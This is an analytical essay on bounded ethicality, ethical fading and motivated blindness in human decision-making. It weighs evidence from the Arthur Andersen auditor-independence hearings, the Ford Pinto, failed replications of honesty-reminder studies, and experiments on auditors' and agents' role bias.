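# Bounded ethicality and ethical fading: how well-meaning insiders miss their own conflicts of interest

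## What bounded ethicality means and why people miss their own conflicts of interest

Bounded ethicality is a term from behavioural ethics, the study of how people actually behave when they face moral choices. It refers to systematic limits on ethical judgment that lead people to break their own moral standards without realising it. In 2005, Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji used the idea to explain why honest professionals fail to see that they have a stake in what they are judging, in *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*. *On Behavioral Ethics*, an excerpt from Bazerman and Tenbrunsel's 2011 book *Blind Spots*, applies the term to decisions that harm others in ways that conflict with the decision-maker's own conscious beliefs. The same account includes ethical fading, in which people lose sight of the moral side of a decision, and motivated blindness,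 in which they fail to notice wrongdoing that they have an interest in not noticing.

Someone has a conflict of interest when they owe others an impartial judgment but have a stake in, or a loyalty to, one outcome. Auditors are a standard example. Investors rely on them to check a company's accounts, but the company pays the auditor and can dismiss it. By 2000 the large American accounting firms were also selling consulting services to companies they audited, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, proposed banning some of those sales.

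Joseph Berardino of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, opposed the plan in July at the SEC's *Hearing on Auditor Independence* (2000). When the chairman, Arthur Levitt, asked him whether auditors had even an appearance problem, Berardino said no. His written statement, *Testimony of Joseph F. Berardino on Behalf of Arthur Andersen*, adds that no factual evidence linked consulting to any failed audit, and that auditors who know more about a client do better audits.

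Chugh and colleagues use this episode as an illustration, though they get some of it wrong. They say that Berardino, as Andersen's chief executive, told the SEC that auditors' professionalism and objectivity took care of the problem. In 2000 he ran the firm's North American audit practice; he became chief executive in January 2001, according to Frontline's *Joseph Berardino* (2002). His recorded arguments were mostly about talent, knowledge and choice. He came closest to the professionalism argument in September, when he and Steinel argued in *Summary of Intended Testimony of Joseph F. Berardino and Gail Steinel* that auditors and audit committees (the board members who oversee a company's accounts) were best placed to judge independence. A competitor, James Copeland of Deloitte & Touche, appealed most plainly to character. At the September session of the SEC's *Hearing on Auditor Independence*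 (2000), he said that audits depend on the "integrity, independence of mind and competence of our people", with or without consulting work.

Chugh and colleagues also write that the SEC then did too little. Palmrose and Saul (2001) report in *The Push for Auditor Independence* that in November 2000 the SEC did bar firms from selling certain consulting services to audit clients and require companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. Andersen's client Enron collapsed a year later. Prosecutors indicted Andersen for obstruction of justice in the Enron investigation (the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005), and Berardino stepped down in March 2002. Even then, he told Frontline that he saw no evidence that consulting fees swayed auditors' conclusions.

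Berardino may well have meant what he said. An auditor who reads every doubtful figure the way the client would like, and signs in good faith, does investors the same harm as a corrupt auditor who knowingly signs false accounts to keep the client. George Loewenstein, a professor of economics and psychology, told the SEC on the day of Berardino's first appearance that arguments for reform often assumed corruption, but that unintentional bias was the more fundamental problem. The distinction matters for policy because threats and moral appeals can only work on people who know they are doing wrong.

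Bazerman, testifying alongside him, predicted that the commissioners could wait another 15 years and still not find one audit that consulting fees had demonstrably tainted. He compared the problem to smoking, which kills people even though nobody can say which people. This is a fair answer to the demand for a single proven case, but it also means that Andersen's fall cannot prove the theory.

### From bounded rationality to bounded ethicality

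Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, introduced bounded rationality in the 1950s. He argued that real decision-makers have limited information, time and mental capacity, whereas economists had modelled people as if they could weigh every option. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky then showed that the resulting mistakes follow patterns, and "bounded" came to mean limited in predictable ways.

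Simon saw an ethical side to this. In 1983 he observed that people who give an important part of their lives to an activity come to value it more than they did before, and that most such bias "cannot be described correctly as rooted in dishonesty". In 2000 Mahzarin Banaji and R. Bhaskar extended the idea to stereotypes, arguing that the ordinary workings of memory and thought produce stereotyped beliefs, and that ethical failures follow.

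Chugh and colleagues extended the claim from stereotyping to ethical decisions in general and added a motive. People usually misjudge a probability just because the problem is hard. But ethical decisions nearly always affect the person making them, and that person's wish to think well of themselves pushes the errors in one direction.

Chugh and Kern (2016) revised the definition in *A dynamic and cyclical model of bounded ethicality*, conceding that the original described the phenomenon better than it explained the underlying psychology. Their version concerns the processes by which people enhance and protect their view of themselves as ethical. These processes can lead to good or bad conduct, depending on whether people feel that this view is under threat. The revision is more complete but harder to test, because it predicts nothing unless someone can say beforehand which kind of conduct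 will follow. The 2005 version remains the relevant one for conflicts of interest.

### The argument of 2005

The argument has four steps:

1. People see themselves as moral, competent and deserving.
2. These are the qualities that would seem to make someone immune to a conflict of interest. A moral person resists unfair gain, a competent person judges correctly, and a deserving person has earned whatever advantage results.
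3. People therefore conclude that their own conflicts are harmless, or do not see them as conflicts at all.
4. So they take no precautions, and the bias operates unchecked.

For the moral self-view, Chugh and colleagues cite five studies from a 1998 dissertation by D. A. Armor. About 85% of participants rated themselves more objective than their average peer, and they still did so after learning that most people do. The evidence on competence concerns how people choose the standards they judge themselves by. In a study of environmental behaviour, participants gave more weight to the activities on which they scored well. A keen recycler who refuses to take the bus, for example, can decide that recycling is what matters. The evidence on deservingness is that when co-authors, spouses or joint Nobel prize winners each estimate their share of the work, the shares add up to more than 100%.

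These findings are weaker than they look. If "average peer" means the median person, at most 50 people in 100 can be above average, so if 85 claim to be, at least 35 are wrong. But up to 50 may be right, and we can't tell from the figure which ones. If "average" means the arithmetic mean, a few very biased people could lower it enough for all 85 to be right. In the recycling result, perhaps people recycle because they already thought recycling was important. And spouses may overclaim because each remembers their own chores better than the other's, rather than out of vanity.

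An experiment on fairness comes closer to a real conflict of interest. Kristina Diekmann and colleagues had MBA students divide resources between two divisions of a company and judge how fair the split was. Students whose side came out ahead found the split more appropriate than a similar one favouring their rivals, even when it gave them more than they had first thought right. The effect grew when information about who deserved what was vague. Vagueness probably also affects how moral people think they are. People soon find out if they are bad at tennis, but they seldom get accurate feedback on how honest they are compared with others.

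The argument holds even for people who are right to think they are honest, because being honest doesn't make their judgment safe. Integrity protects against temptation, but people have to notice a temptation to resist it. If bias enters earlier, while someone is deciding what the evidence means, an honest person has no more warning of it than a dishonest one. Supporting this argument requires evidence that honest people are biased without noticing, and that they exempt themselves when they hear about such bias.

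There is direct evidence that people exempt themselves from the bias they expect in others. Loewenstein described to the SEC a series of experiments in which participants played plaintiff or defendant in a lawsuit and predicted what a neutral judge would award. The researchers explained the self-serving bias to some participants and tested them to make sure they understood it. These participants then expected their opponents to be highly biased but still believed that they would not be biased themselves. Paying people for accurate predictions did not reduce the bias either, which suggests that they were not slanting their answers on purpose. Loewenstein extended these findings to working auditors by analogy, so that part of the argument needs evidence from experiments with auditors.

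### Visible and invisible conflicts

The auditor's conflict is visible because anyone can see who pays the fee. The auditor typically acknowledges the conflict and promises to be unbiased anyway. Chugh and colleagues also describe a second kind of conflict, which they call invisible. It comes from loyalty to one's own group, and acting on that loyalty feels like generosity or team spirit. For example, an employer who owes shareholders the best available recruit, but feels more at ease with candidates of one race or sex, has a conflict that no disclosure form would reveal.

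Chugh and colleagues use the example of academic citation. Scholars ought to cite whoever contributed to the subject. In 1994 Anthony Greenwald and Eric Schuh sorted social scientists by whether their surnames were Jewish or non-Jewish, and found that authors had 41% greater odds of citing someone from their own category. For example, if authors with non-Jewish surnames gave 20 of every 100 citations to authors with Jewish surnames, odds 41% higher would mean that authors with Jewish surnames gave that group about 26 of every 100. The pattern held even among researchers who study prejudice. Chugh and colleagues presume that nobody set out to exclude anyone, which is plausible, but we can't tell from citation counts what the scholars intended. Scholars also cite people they trained with or met at conferences, and these networks could produce the same pattern even if nobody preferred their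 own group.

The chapter's wider evidence on invisible conflicts comes from the Implicit Association Test. People sort words and pictures at speed, and sorting faster when, say, "flower" goes with "pleasant" is treated as a sign of an automatic preference. In *The Social Psychology of Ordinary Ethical Failures*, Bazerman and Banaji (2004) also rely on the test and on research into how much behaviour escapes conscious control. Psychologists have since disputed both the test and that research. Critics of the test say that one person's score can vary considerably between sittings and that scores predict behaviour only weakly. Defenders reply that small effects add up over many people and decisions, though they too warn against treating a single score as a diagnosis. In the research on conscious control, other laboratories failed to replicate several well-known experiments in which subtle cues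 seemed to steer behaviour.

This problem affects much of the case for invisible conflicts of interest. It affects the case for visible conflicts much less, because that case requires only that people misjudge their own impartiality, which an experimenter can test by assigning them a side and asking for their honest prediction.

Chugh and colleagues say that invisible conflicts of interest pervade every decision involving the self, and they even count a preference for somebody else's group as a "conflict of non-interest". Used this broadly, the term "conflict of interest" no longer distinguishes an auditor with a consulting contract from one without. Rules about conflicts of interest have to make that distinction, so it seems better to keep the term for identifiable stakes and loyalties and to call the rest bias.

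### Hypocrisy, disengagement and motivated reasoning

Bazerman and Tenbrunsel use "moral hypocrisy" to mean judging one's own transgressions more leniently than the same acts by others. In the experiment they describe, people who had divided a resource unfairly found this less objectionable than did people who watched someone else do it. A hypocrite in this sense knows what happened but judges it leniently, while a person under bounded ethicality may not notice that there was anything to judge.

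Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off disapproval of their own actions, for instance by using euphemisms or shifting responsibility to a superior. It lets them justify conduct that would otherwise trouble them.

Motivated reasoning is harder to separate from bounded ethicality, since it is one of the processes by which bounded ethicality works. It means reasoning towards the conclusion one would like on any subject, including whether one's football team committed a foul. Bounded ethicality concerns only ethical choices that involve the self, but it also includes ordinary limits of attention and memory. Chugh and Kern also distinguish their account from an earlier theory, "bounded personal ethics", in which people automatically protect their interests. In their own account, people automatically protect their good opinion of themselves.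 The two usually coincide, but a person with no money at stake can still have a self-image to defend.

### Are people to blame for lapses they cannot see?

Chugh and colleagues write that bounded ethicality is not an issue of honesty, which could be taken as an excuse for biased judgment. Philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. By this argument, people who cannot detect a bias in their own judgment cannot correct it, so they have no duty to do so and deserve no blame. Taken further, the argument would undermine professional ethics generally, since a code that requires auditors to be objective would require something beyond human ability.

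That argument applies only to the moment of judgment. A driver who has fallen asleep cannot steer, but could have decided not to set out exhausted. Likewise, an auditor who cannot sense a consulting fee's influence can still know that the fee exists. Chugh and colleagues recommend removing oneself from the conflict, which requires no insight into one's own mind. Lesser precautions also help. In the lawsuit experiments that Loewenstein described to the SEC, the bias shrank substantially when participants read the case before learning which side they were on. If insiders are to blame, it is for neglecting such precautions.

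A defender of the excuse can answer that people who think themselves immune see no reason for precautions, and that participants who learned about the bias still exempted themselves. This answer has some force, but much less once someone has seen the evidence. People who know that nearly everyone in their position is biased and feels unbiased can no longer treat feeling unbiased as a reason to think they are the exception. This argument was put to the accounting firms in public in July 2000.

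People have a stronger excuse for missing invisible conflicts. A scholar has no fee or contract as a warning that a reference list is slanted, and one list is too short to reveal the slant. The pattern appears only when someone counts references across many authors, so journals and employers, who can do the counting, have more of a duty to look for it than the person compiling the list.

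## Ethical fading: how the moral side of a decision drops out of view

Ethical fading is a proposed explanation for bounded ethicality. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) introduced the term in *Ethical Fading* for the process by which the moral side of a decision drops out of view, so that people never apply their moral standards to it. A manager may have strong views about lying, for example, but they make no difference if she thinks she is only deciding what price to quote.

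In the original account, people deceive themselves into believing they have kept to their principles while acting in their own interest. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, put more weight on attention, arguing that whatever matters most to the person's goal, such as closing a deal, masks the ethical features of the situation. On this account, people may never notice the moral problem, whereas self-deception presumably involves noticing it at some level. Codreanu (2026), in *Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability*, uses the term more broadly, for a gradual process in which moral considerations lose prominence in an organisation's routines.

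### What helps ethics to fade

Euphemism is one of four "enablers" of self-deception that Tenbrunsel and Messick name. Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical Fading* gives the example of people who say they "greased the wheels" when they paid a bribe. The Prindle Institute's *The Dangers of Ethical Fading in the Workplace* describes US Army officers who had more requirements than they could meet, falsely reported that they had met them, and called this "fudging" or "checking the box". But people also choose euphemisms because they know how the plain words would sound, so using one doesn't prove that a person has lost sight of the moral side of a decision.

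The slippery slope, where each step is only slightly worse than the last, also enables ethical fading. In *Ethical Breakdowns*, Bazerman and Tenbrunsel (2011) imagine an auditor whose client stretches the rules one year, commits a minor violation the next, and commits a worse one the year after. By the fourth year, the auditor may approve accounts that would have looked plainly illegal if the earlier accounts had been clean.

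People also misjudge who caused what. In 2005 the drug company Merck sold two cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, which raised the price of one by about 1,000% while Merck kept making both. Bazerman and colleagues based an experiment on the case. Some participants read that a company had raised a drug's price from $3 to $9 a pill. Others read that it had sold the rights to a smaller company, which then charged $15. Participants judged the company more harshly when it raised the price itself, although patients paid less. A third group read both versions and judged the sale less ethical.

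This reversal suggests that people care about the outcome but overlook it when nothing prompts a comparison. The participants were bystanders, though. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel assume that Merck sold the drugs to avoid bad headlines, and if so, its managers had noticed the ethical problem. Moore (2016), in *Always the hero to ourselves*, describes more direct evidence that people disown things. In one study, participants' feelings about themselves at the time affected whether they believed a voice they heard was their own, but recognizing a voice is very different from making a business decision.

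The remaining enabler is that people see a situation from their own position. A fishing-boat owner knows her own debts better than she knows her rivals', so her fair share of a limited catch looks larger to her than to them. Rees and colleagues cite research in which most people negotiating over scarce resources unknowingly took more than others believed they deserved.

### Before, during and after a decision

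In 2010, Tenbrunsel, Bazerman and two colleagues added a model of when ethical fading happens. Suppose a woman is about to negotiate the sale of her business. Beforehand, she thinks about her values and the kind of person she would like to be, and predicts that she will be open about the firm's problems. The model attributes this prediction to her "should self". During the negotiation, her "want self" takes over. She thinks about practical concerns instead of her principles, and hides a problem to close the deal. Afterwards, the should self returns, and she remembers the negotiation as more honest than it was.

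Because her memory matches her prediction, she has no reason to predict differently next time. In a Notre Dame News article, Tenbrunsel concludes that it is no surprise most people wrongly believe they are more ethical than most of their peers.

However, people can fail to do what they predicted without any ethical fading. Someone on a diet may plan to order a salad but order cake, knowing that it breaks the diet. Similarly, the want self can win while the person is still aware of the moral question. Ethical fading concerns what people have in mind while they act, which is the hardest part of the model to observe.

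### The Ford Pinto

The Ford Pinto is the standard illustration of ethical fading. Ford rushed the small car into production in 1970 under competition from Volkswagen and others. Its fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in rear-end collisions. Engineers discovered the danger in crash tests before production began, but the assembly line was ready and Ford's leaders went ahead. Pinto fires killed or injured more than two dozen people before Ford recalled the car.

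In Bazerman and Tenbrunsel's reading, Ford's executives put dollar values on a redesign, lawsuits and lives, and found that paying off the lawsuits would be cheaper than fixing the car. The calculation made the choice look like a business decision, and the executives lost sight of its moral side. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel suspect that few if any of the executives believed they were making an unethical choice.

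That is an assumption about what the executives had in mind, and some of the quoted evidence points the other way. A Ford official told the magazine *Mother Jones* in 1977 that anyone who took the problem to Lee Iacocca, the executive vice-president closely involved in the launch, would have been fired, because safety was taboo with him. This suggests that employees noticed the danger but kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs.

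The cost-benefit analysis is also weaker evidence than it looks. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford prepared it for federal regulators in 1973. The Pinto was already on sale by then, so the analysis can't have shaped the decision to launch it. The analysis also concerned fuel leaks when cars in general roll over, rather than the Pinto's rear-end collisions.

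Dennis Gioia, a more junior employee, provides better evidence for fading. He coordinated recalls at Ford in the early 1970s and later became a management professor. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992), he wrote that he had voted against recalling the Pinto and had not seen an ethical question in it at the time. He may well be right, but he had an obvious reason to remember it this way, and the three-phase model predicts that people will remember their conduct as better than it was.

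### Experiments on penalties, frames and losses

A decision frame is the kind of decision people think they are making. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, tested whether a penalty could change it. Participants played manufacturers in an industry that emitted toxic gas. To head off legislation, the manufacturers had agreed to run costly equipment that limited the emissions. Some participants learned that they would face a modest fine for breaking the agreement, and others that they would not. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel (2011), in *Stumbling into bad behavior*, report that the participants who faced a fine cheated more, even though a fine should make cheating less attractive.

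Tenbrunsel and Messick also asked participants what kind of decision they were making. Although the options included legal, environmental and personal decisions, 96% chose either "business" or "ethical". The results suggested that a weak fine led people to see the decision as a business one rather than an ethical one. A further experiment supported the idea that how people see the decision then determines whether they take the size of the fine into account.

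The result has other explanations. A small fine may suggest that the authorities consider the offence minor, or that they expect other firms to cheat. Someone who draws either conclusion can cheat more while still seeing the decision as an ethical one. Participants who had already decided to cheat may also have called the choice a business decision to excuse it.

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication. The closest test is Sooy's *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance* (2016), which tested 480 experienced participants using an adapted version of the pollution scenario and another about misleading investors. Those who saw the choice as an ethical one complied more often. But every participant faced some penalty, so Sooy could not compare a weak fine with none. He also found that a penalty can draw attention to ethics. When managers would bear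 the penalty personally, they were more likely to see the choice as an ethical one if they would also have to admit fault.

In *It's Just Business*, Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2021) dealt with the problem of excuses by assigning people a frame instead of asking which one they had used. People given a business frame misrepresented information to a counterpart more than those given an ethical frame did. In a pretest with 100 participants, those in the business frame wrote more about costs and benefits, while those in the ethical frame showed more concern for others and thought more abstractly. In three further studies, the researchers could make misrepresentation more or less common by encouraging these ways of thinking directly.

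This is better evidence that frames affect behaviour, but it isn't an independent replication, because Tenbrunsel was on the team. It also doesn't establish that people stop seeing the ethical side of a decision, since someone who weighs the costs and benefits of a lie may know that it is a lie. The team dropped the hypothesis that a business frame makes people focus more on themselves after early studies did not support it. In 2019 Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman had suggested that large incentives cause ethical fading through a similar increase in self-focus.

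In *Bounded Ethicality*, Kern and Chugh (2009) tested whether people behave less ethically when they see an outcome as a possible loss. They told some participants that they had a 25% chance of gaining something and others that they had a 75% chance of losing it, which are the same odds. In one experiment, 55 undergraduates rated how likely they would be to hire a consultant to gather inside information about a competitor. Their ratings averaged 4.66 on a seven-point scale in the loss frame and 3.77 in the gain frame. In another experiment, 46 part-time MBA students negotiated for a buyer who had reason to hide its plans for a property. In the loss frame, 65% lied about or misrepresented the plans, compared with 33% in the gain frame.

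Kern and Chugh then tested whether the effect depends on time pressure. They asked 93 people to imagine selling a stereo before a trip and to rate how likely they would be to invent a rival offer. Those who had to answer on instinct gave an average rating of 5.46 in the loss frame and 3.88 in the gain frame. Among those told to take their time, the frame made no significant difference. Kern and Chugh concluded that the loss frame works through automatic thinking, which reflection can override.

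The evidence for this is thin. Each of the four groups had only about 23 people, and the result for time pressure only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The time pressure was only an instruction, which shortened the average response time from 13.3 seconds to 10.2. Reflection also didn't make people more honest overall. If the groups were of similar size, the averages imply that people who took their time were less willing to lie in the loss frame but if anything slightly more willing in the gain frame.

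Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, also question whether automatic responses explain why time pressure strengthens framing effects. They propose that people in a hurry look at different information first, which would fit the attention version of ethical fading.

No independent team appears to have repeated the stereo experiment, but the wider claim about losses has some independent support. Simon Schindler and Stefan Pfattheicher reported in *The Frame of the Game* (2017) that people cheated more at dice and coin tosses to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

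### Do moral reminders bring ethics back?

If people do wrong because ethics has faded from view, reminding them of it should make them behave better. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published the best-known test of this idea in 2008. They asked 229 people to write down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. Participants then searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to exactly 10. Two participants, chosen at random, would receive $10 for every grid they reported solving.

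Half of the participants kept their worksheets, so nobody could check their reports. Among them, those who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had listed Commandments claimed 2.77. Participants who handed in their worksheets solved about 3.1 whichever list they had written, so the reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) describes a preregistered replication in 25 laboratories, which used a protocol the original authors had approved. The main analysis covered 4,674 people in 19 of the laboratories. Among those who could cheat, people who had listed the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more grids than people who had listed books. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which rules out anything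 close to the original effect.

This counts less against ethical fading than it seems to, because there was so little cheating to prevent. Among people who had listed books, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, compared with 1.16 in the original. Still, the reminder didn't eliminate even this small amount. Among people who had listed the Commandments, the difference was 0.24 grids.

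A test of signatures does not have this problem. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Bazerman and three colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top, before giving their figures, rather than at the bottom. They argued that signing first brings ethics to mind before people have the chance to cheat, which is what ethical fading would predict. They ran two small laboratory experiments and a field experiment with 13,488 car-insurance customers. Governments around the world tried to apply the finding.

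Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, found no such effect in six studies with 5,794 participants. The team included all five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper. The last study was a preregistered replication of the first laboratory experiment, with 1,235 people instead of 101. Of those who signed at the bottom, 56% cheated, so there was ample room for a reminder to reduce cheating. But signing at the top had no detectable effect on how many people cheated or by how much.

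Kristal and colleagues also noticed that, before the field experiment began, cars in one group had been driven about 75,000 miles on average and cars in the other about 60,000. Random assignment should not produce that gap in so large a sample. In August 2021 the research blog *Data Colada* published evidence that someone had fabricated the mileage data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month. In 2023 the blog also reported signs of tampering in the first laboratory experiment.

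Kristal and colleagues tested only the effect of where people sign, and left open whether oaths and honour codes work. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (2024), and ten of the oaths raised compliance in a tax game by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. But an oath is a promise as well as a reminder, so it could also restrain people who knew all along that evasion was wrong.

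A defender of ethical fading can argue that brief reminders are a poor test of how people frame decisions at work. Sales targets, job titles and office vocabulary keep people thinking in business terms for years, and two minutes spent recalling the Ten Commandments may not be enough to change that. Overclaiming on a puzzle is also such an obvious lie that people may never lose sight of its moral side, in which case a reminder would not change how they see it.

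I think this defence works better for the Commandments than for the signature, which was part of the form on which people cheated. It also raises a problem for the theory's own evidence, because the experiments on fines and losses relied on equally brief cues. If a sentence about a modest fine can make people overlook the ethics of a decision, it is not clear why a signed declaration should be too weak to remind them. And if laboratory cues are a poor guide to the workplace, the theory's claim about the workplace is largely untested.

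### Do people miss the moral issue or ignore it?

The rival explanation is that people notice the moral issue and go ahead anyway. Much of the evidence fits both explanations. In a 1998 experiment, Tenbrunsel found that negotiators misrepresented information more when they had a chance to win $100 than when they could win $1. The simplest reading is that people lie more when they stand to gain more money. Rees and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that incentives could also make people focus on themselves rather than on the ethics of the situation.

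Some of the evidence favours the rival explanation. In Kern and Chugh's property negotiation, buyers in the loss frame later admitted to more dishonesty than the other buyers and reported using more tactics that the questionnaire described as misrepresentation. They may have lost sight of the lies while negotiating, but they were aware of them when they filled in the questionnaire. Under the three-phase model, they should by then have remembered themselves as having behaved well.

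Other cases fall somewhere in between. As an example of ethical fading, Rees and colleagues quote a trader who had watched Bernard Madoff's fraudulent fund produce steady gains that traders knew were statistically impossible. The trader recalled that everyone was curious, but "You'd stop yourself from wondering." This sounds more like someone who noticed enough to avoid looking further, which fits the self-deception version of the theory but not the version based on attention.

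Better experiments could test whether people cheat knowingly or fail to notice the moral issue. People who know they are cheating should take more care to hide it than people who haven't noticed a moral issue and so see nothing to hide. They should also cheat less when the risk of detection rises. Researchers could also interrupt randomly chosen participants just before they act and ask what they are considering. The question would have to be open, because mentioning ethics would remind participants of it. Comparing them with uninterrupted participants would show whether being asked had changed their behaviour.

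In a third test, researchers would present a decision whose moral side is easy to miss and tell some participants exactly who could be harmed. If the issue had faded, many of them should change their minds, whereas people who had already seen it should mostly stick with their choice. For real cases such as the Pinto, emails and meeting notes from the time would be more useful than interviews years later, especially if they show people raising the danger or asking colleagues not to put it in writing.

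## Motivated blindness and biased judgment under a conflict of interest

Motivated blindness is the failure to notice wrongdoing when one has an interest in missing it. Unlike ethical fading, which mostly concerns a person's own decisions, it mostly concerns other people's conduct, so it matters most for people whose job is to check on others.

Bazerman and Tenbrunsel give the example of credit-rating agencies, firms such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's that grade how likely a bond is to be repaid. Investors rely on the grades, but the bank that issues the bond chooses the agency and pays it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grade to thousands of securities built from risky American mortgages. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that grade in 2006, according to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by a commission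 that Congress set up.

The fees may not have caused the inaccurate ratings, since many investors with their own money at stake were just as wrong about house prices. At least some people at the agencies noticed the problem. In April 2007, an analyst at Standard & Poor's told a colleague that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

That analyst had seen the problem and carried on. Others see a problem but keep quiet out of fear, as Ford's employees apparently did over the Pinto. From the outside, both look the same as motivated blindness, but the remedies differ. Protecting employees from retaliation may help those who are frightened to speak up, but it doesn't help those who haven't noticed a problem.

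Indirect blindness is a separate error, in which people judge harm more leniently when someone causes it through a third party. The participants who objected less when a drug company sold its rights than when it raised the price itself made this error, and they had no stake in the answer. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and Sany (2021) repeated an older experiment in which people preferred harm caused as a by-product to harm done directly. They found the same preference in two samples, though weaker than in the original. This supports indirect blindness only by analogy, because harm as a by-product isn't quite the same as harm through a third party.

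### Auditors judging a company's accounts

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five short cases to 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Nine of the auditors later withdrew their answers. In each case, a company proposed how to account for something that the rules did not clearly settle, such as when to record revenue. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor. The others read that they were working for an outside investor who was considering investing in the company.

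Across five cases, auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.037). When asked what the right accounting would be, the company's auditors again leaned towards the company, but the difference was not significant. Some auditors had to work out their own answer before judging the company's, but this did not detectably protect them from bias.

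The effect is small, but the conflict of interest was also weak, since participants had no real client or fee and did not have to defend their answers. The auditors also had reason to guard against bias, because all of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its conviction and had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". Moore and colleagues find it striking that the role still made a difference. However, the heading also told the auditors what the researchers were looking for, and some may have given the answers they thought were wanted.

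The experiment had no neutral group, so we can't tell whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's were too strict. Because the cases had no clear right answer, an auditor who approved the accounts was not overlooking wrongdoing. The result is evidence that auditors' judgment favors whoever hires them. This bias could lead to motivated blindness, but it is not the same thing.

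### Agents with a reason to be accurate

In their second experiment, Moore and colleagues looked at whether people believe their own biased judgments. They put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The buyer and seller each valued it, the agents commented on their clients' figures and recommended prices, and the buyer and seller then negotiated.

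The agents also gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They were instructed to be as impartial as they could, and they earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of a figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance. The professors had valued the company at $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

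As in the lawsuit experiments, the bias persisted when the agents were rewarded for accuracy, which suggests that they believed their figures, at least roughly. The reward was small, but they had nothing to gain by ignoring it. This is role bias, in which acting for one side shifts a person's private judgment toward that side, whether or not money depends on the result.

Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents earned money. Some received a flat $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some could receive up to $10 in "future business" if the client chose to give it. The type of pay had no detectable effect on the agents' private valuations, but their role had a large effect. The researchers concluded that answering to a client influenced the agents' beliefs more than money did.

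The experiment was too small to show whether sharing in the client's gains, rather than earning a flat fee, widened the gap between buyers' and sellers' agents. It had 56 agents in six groups, or about nine in each. Given how much individual valuations varied, the margin of error on that comparison is roughly $8 million either way, as large as the whole effect of role. Pay could have made the bias much worse without the researchers being able to detect it.

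There is better evidence that people can become biased without any financial stake. In the third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a flat $9. The sellers' agents still valued the company at $16.5 million on average, compared with $11.3 million for the buyers' agents. The researchers also varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged paperwork, and some chatted with them about their home towns and hobbies first. Agents who never met their clients skewed their valuations in their clients' favour by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

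The reason for the role's effect is less clear. Agents saw their client's valuation before giving their own, and people who have just seen a high number tend to guess high. In the second experiment, the agents' private figures followed their clients' public ones fairly closely (a correlation of 0.63), but the effect of role remained when the researchers adjusted for this. They also suggest that people more easily recall arguments they have already made for one side. If that is the main cause, someone could become biased without wanting any particular answer, and the term "motivated" would be partly inaccurate.

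### How much did the agents know?

These agents seem to have been at least partly aware of their bias. When Moore and colleagues asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how far their role had biased their private valuation, the average answer in the second experiment was 4.6. The question may have suggested the idea to some of them, but many evidently found it plausible.

The agents went wrong over the size of the bias. Sellers' agents thought that their role had raised their valuations by $0.89 million on average, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. In fact, the group averages were $3.6 million above the professors' figure and $4.2 million below it. (Moore and colleagues give the first gap as $2.9 million, which does not match their own averages.)

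Those gaps might partly reflect differences between amateurs and professors rather than bias. Comparing the two sides avoids this problem, because both were amateurs. Their valuations were $7.8 million apart, and the agents' estimates of their bias accounted for only about $1 million of that. In the third experiment, the estimates accounted for about $1.75 million of a $5.2 million gap. The answer scale stopped at $3 million in either direction, which may have made the agents seem slightly less aware of their bias than they were, but the average answers were well within those limits.

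Agents also overestimated their own accuracy. In the third experiment, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

Being partly aware of a bias may be no safer than being unaware of it. An agent who believes her role has inflated her estimate by $1 million can subtract that amount and feel she has dealt with the problem, while most of the bias remains.

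Other loyalties can work against role bias. Ronald King tested this in *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game* (2002), in which participants played managers and auditors for money. Managers could send the auditors reassuring messages that were free to send and impossible to verify. Auditors who acted alone trusted these messages too much. When auditors belonged to a group that pressured its members to follow its norms, the bias disappeared.

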